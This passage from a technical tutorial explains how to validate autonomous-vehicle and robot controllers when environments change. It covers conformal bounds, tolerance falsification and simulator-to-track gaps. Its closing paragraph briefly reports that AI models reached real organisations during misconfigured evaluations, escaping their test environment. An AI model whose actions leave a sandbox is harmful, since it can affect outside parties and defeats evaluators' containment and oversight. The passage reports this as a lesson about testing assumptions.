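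This guarantee does not include the confidence level α from the first depot, because it does not depend on whether the intervals were correct there. But α still affects the result because it determines how wide the intervals are. Suppose five of the 50 commands failed. With the 95 per cent interval, the engineers are 40 per cent sure that the risk is at most 11.8 per cent. With the wider 99 per cent interval from the same log, they are 59 per cent sure that it is at most 14.6 per cent. Peper and colleagues find the same trade-off between confidence and a lower risk bound in both of their case studies.

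The method also assumes that the controller and the dynamics are known and fixed. Only perception varies in the systems studied, so new data could show that fog has made the camera less accurate, but a slippery road would require a different model because it changes the dynamics. Collecting the data requires the true state at every step, which a simulator provides automatically but which may not be available at a real site.

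### What the validation detected

Peper and colleagues tested change detection on a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a wall. The agent knows its own position but gets only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each to build the model. They then recorded 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments, four unchanged and ten with a constant bias added to the estimates.

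| Environment | Runs that succeeded | 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| Four unchanged | 100% | 65 to 78% |
| Ten with a bias of 2.45 to 3.00 | 2.5 to 50.5% | 0% |

Any threshold between 0 and 65 per cent separates the two groups perfectly. But these are easy cases, since the smallest bias in the table makes the agent fail half the time. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not confidently say whether those environments lay outside the model. A tester most needs help with those environments, where the agent may have started to fail but still succeeds in most runs.

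The values of 65 to 78 per cent are medians over the cells, so they are also not the 1 − γ of the guarantee, which requires every cell to lie inside its intervals. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a cell with few recordings gets a very low value in any environment. But the median can hide the cell that matters most for a safety claim. If the truck's brakes have changed only at speed 3, the values for speeds 1, 2 and 3 might be 95, 95 and 0 per cent. The median is then 95 per cent, although failures at speed 3 cause most of the accidents. Even the lowest value can be too high, because the probability that all cells lie inside their intervals at once is usually lower.

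For the Mountain Car model, the guaranteed chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 99.91 per cent from two starting states. In the first, the car is at position 0.2, moving at its top speed of 0.07 per step towards the goal at 0.45. Under the benchmark's standard equations, the car reaches the goal in four steps from the first state and three from the second, even if the engine pushes backwards all the way. No camera error could prevent success from either state, so these figures provide little evidence about the vision system.

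Peper and colleagues validated this model on 50 new episodes with the same image noise they had used to build it, and tested changed environments only with the waypoint agent. They also show how stronger noise affects single pictures of a car at position −0.46. The network's error was 0.01 without noise, 0.25 at the noise level used to build the model, 0.46 at two and a half times that level, and 0.58 at five times, which exceeds the model's limit of 0.5 for position errors. One picture is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but a guarantee based on the model does not cover errors above that limit.

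### The smallest change that causes a violation

Data from the new environment may not exist yet. Engineers can then calculate in advance how much change the controller tolerates. They describe the environment by a list of parameters θ, such as brake strength or friction, with normal values θ₀. The controller tolerates a change if no trace under the new parameters violates the property. Tolerance falsification looks for the smallest change that it does not tolerate:

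$$\min_{\theta}\; \lVert \theta-\theta_0 \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\text{traces under } \theta} \rho(\varphi,\text{trace}) < 0.$$

If the brakes always respond but each command lowers the speed by 0.7 instead of 1, the controller under test, starting at v = 3 and d = 5, moves the truck 2.3, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2 cells and stops it exactly at the end of the line. The controller therefore tolerates a 30 per cent loss of brake strength. As the first section showed, it also tolerates a distance sensor that overstates the distance by up to two cells.

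Much smaller changes can make the truck run off the end if both occur together. Brakes that are 9 per cent weaker lengthen the stop from 3 cells to 3.54. If the sensor also overestimates the distance by 1.5 cells, the truck has only 3.5 cells in which to stop and runs off the end. A tester who varied one parameter at a time would have reported a comfortable margin for both.

Whether this combination is the "smallest" change depends on how the engineer weighs a percentage loss of braking against a sensor error measured in cells. It is about the smallest if a 50 per cent loss of braking counts as much as a five-cell sensor error. If the sensor is so reliable that a one-cell error should count as much as the 50 per cent loss, the smallest change that causes a violation is a brake loss of about 29 per cent with a sensor error of 0.1 cells. The engineer has to choose this scale, ideally from records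 of how brakes and sensors age.

For most controllers, nobody can calculate the limit by hand, but a search for it can work in two layers. The outer layer proposes parameters, and the inner layer looks for a violating trace under them, using the methods in "Generating test cases that make the controller fail". Trying 100 parameter settings with 100 simulations each takes 10,000 simulations.

For the truck with weaker brakes, minimising the sum of the change's size and the robustness in a single search gives the wrong answer. The engineers wanted the smallest change that causes a violation. On the scale where a 50 per cent loss has size 1, a 30 per cent loss has size 0.6 and robustness 0, for a sum of 0.6. A 50 per cent loss has robustness −2.5, for a sum of −1.5, so the search ranks it ahead of the smaller loss.

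If the search finds a violation at some distance from the normal parameters, the controller's tolerance is at most that distance. The search cannot prove that all smaller changes are safe, because the inner layer may have missed a violating trace. The search also varies only the listed parameters.

### Conformal limits with a margin for change

Conformal prediction, introduced in "What a set of passed tests shows", gives a lower limit for the robustness of the next run if old and new runs are exchangeable. A tester can buy protection against a limited change by accepting a looser limit. The size of the change can be measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any one event. If this distance is at most ε, the next run's robustness reaches the limit with probability at least

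$$1-\delta-\varepsilon,$$

since the event "the robustness is at least the limit" cannot lose more than ε. To restore the original 1 − δ, the tester takes the recorded value in position ⌊(K + 1)(δ − ε)⌋ from the bottom instead of ⌊(K + 1)δ⌋.

In the earlier example with 19 runs, the limit for a 90 per cent guarantee was a robustness of 5. With ε = 0.05, the position drops from 2 to 1 and the limit drops to 4. With any larger ε, the position is 0 and 19 runs give no limit. More runs help only if ε is smaller than δ, which is 0.1 for a 90 per cent guarantee. If the environments may differ by 0.1 or more, this method cannot give that guarantee with any amount of old data.

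The tester has to measure the distance between distributions of complete runs. In the earlier example, the brakes fail on 1 per cent of commands in the simulator and 10 per cent in reality. The two distributions for a single command differ by 0.09, but a stop from v = 3 and d = 5 takes at least three commands. The probability of a stop without failures is 97.0 per cent in the simulator and 72.9 per cent in reality, so the distance for complete runs is 0.24. A tester who used 0.09 would conclude that a robustness of 2 guaranteed at 95 per cent in the simulator holds at 86 per cent in reality, when the true figure is 73 per cent.

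Someone has to supply ε, and the old data contain no information about the new environment. Engineers could estimate ε from real runs in the new environment, but with enough runs they could calculate the limit directly, without the simulator. It is more practical to estimate ε from several earlier sites. If no two of ten depots differed by more than 0.05, an engineer may assume that the eleventh will not differ from them by more than that either, but this is still an assumption about the environment.

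If the environment has already changed, the tester can recalibrate on new data instead of using the margin ε. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies a Mountain Car whose vision network receives blurred images, and sets separate conformal limits on the network's errors for different regions of the car's states. If the calibration runs have the same blur as later runs, the ordinary rule applies. If the blur then gets worse, the tester again needs either a margin or new data.

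### From the simulator to the test track

All these margins depend on how much a simulator differs from reality, which engineers can measure by running the same tests in both. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example with a full-size car. The car ran the Apollo driving software and had to turn right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The safety property required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

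Fremont and colleagues built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California and generated 1,294 simulated cases, which differed in when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. About 2 per cent of the cases violated the property. They chose two cases that were unsafe, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. They then did 23 runs of these seven cases on the real track with a pedestrian dummy.

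| Result in simulation | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe (8 runs) | 3 | 5 |
| safe (15 runs) | 14 | 1 |

The simulation result therefore matched the track result in 62.5 per cent of runs for the unsafe cases and 93.3 per cent for the safe ones. In one of the five confirmed violations, the car hit the dummy. The samples are small, and even if all 23 runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 per cent for the unsafe cases and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the safe ones.

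Even with an agreement rate of 93.3 per cent, the simulator could miss most real violations, because almost all the simulated cases were safe. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, about 1.3 per cent of real runs would involve a violation that the simulator had predicted, and about 6.5 per cent would involve one that it had not. Five out of six real violations would come from cases that had passed in simulation. The true share is probably smaller, because the track tests included 15 cases that were safe in simulation, ten of them chosen for being close to unsafe ones, and the only unpredicted violation was among those ten.

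Repeated runs of the same case also varied widely. In one safe case, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In the violation that the simulator did not predict, the smallest distance was 1.94 metres with the real car and 5.85 metres in the simulator. An operator started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, which caused some of the variation. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

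Fremont and colleagues then asked whether a formal guarantee could carry over from the simulator to reality. They used the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two trajectories in position or timing. If this distance has a known limit, a property that holds with enough margin in the simulator also holds in reality. The average distance between a track run and its repeated simulations was between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds. If a distance of 5 were entirely in position, the car would need a clearance of at least 7.5 metres in simulation to guarantee 2.5 metres on the track. None of the seven cases had a simulated clearance above 5.95 metres, and the researchers concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough for such guarantees.

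### Finding which part of the simulation is wrong

A disagreement between simulator and track does not show whether the sensors or the vehicle's motion caused it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated the two by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. They used a small robot car with a camera and a depth sensor, which had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles in two rooms:

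| Test method | Car's motion | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | real | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with virtual objects added |
| Real test | real | real |

In the two intermediate methods, a motion-capture system tracked the real car 100 times a second and moved its virtual copy to the same place. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran hundreds of matched tests with two driving systems, one a single neural network and the other made of separate modules. Differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only substitute that reproduced the real failures. The tests used indoor tracks a few metres across, so they do not show that perception also matters more than motion for a full-size car on a wet road.

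Few studies measure how often simulated and real tests give different verdicts, which is what a tester most needs to know. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or perception, 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 report pass rates or how often a driver had to take over. A more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour, but a small timing error can change the verdict when the car brakes at the last moment. The review therefore calls for paired tests that report both kinds of disagreement, as in the table of Fremont and colleagues' results.

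### How many physical tests a simulator can replace

If every simulated run has a matching real run, a simple inequality connects the failure rates:

$$\Pr(\text{real run fails}) \le \Pr(\text{simulated run fails}) + \Pr(\text{simulated run passes, real run fails}).$$

Engineers can estimate the first term on the right as precisely as they like by running more simulations, but they can bound the second only with pairs of simulated and real runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the second term is at most 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995 pairs without such a disagreement. But 2,995 real runs without a failure would give the same bound on the real failure rate without a simulator.

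The simulator reduces the number of physical tests only if the engineers can reuse the second term, for example for the next version of the controller. To reuse it, they must argue that the new version does not exploit a simulator flaw that the old one never encountered. Training the controller in the same simulator makes such exploitation more likely. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about how synthetic and real test results align, and call it a first step towards simulation-based claims that statisticians could defend.

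The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's guidelines for automated driving, known as NATM, cover how to evaluate a chain of simulation tools. Both NATM and the protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, use physical tests to decide whether simulation evidence is acceptable. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to turn this general aim into measurable criteria for particular claims, including which differences between simulation and physical tests are acceptable and how an experiment can establish the limit.

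For the truck, a criterion might be that the simulator predicts the stopping position to within one cell. A simulator that meets this criterion can be credible evidence for a controller that always stops with two cells to spare in simulation, but not for the fastest controller, which stops exactly at the end of the line.

### The boundary of the test environment

A test result also depends on where the test environment ends. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a test as an experiment with an explicit boundary, monitors, a way to intervene, and a record of the remaining risks. In its example, a warehouse robot's real controller and gripper are on a test stand and work with a simulated warehouse. The boundary is a separate computer network and a guarded work area, and a safety relay stops the robot if the gripper presses too hard. The test excludes contact with people,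 so this stays on the list of remaining risks.

Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. Suppose engineers have measured the truck's brakes on the real track but have tested its distance sensor only in a simulator. More brake tests would not strengthen the claim that the truck is safe, because that claim also depends on how the sensor performs on the real track.

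A tester who lets a controller try dangerous actions is assuming something about the environment, namely that the effects of those actions stay inside the test. This is easy to ensure for a purely simulated truck, but if the test computer is also connected to a real truck, a command meant for the simulation may accelerate the real one. Engineers can check for this connection before the test by sending a harmless command, such as switching on a lamp that exists only on the real truck.

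In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations depended on the false assumption that the models' actions would stay inside the test environment.
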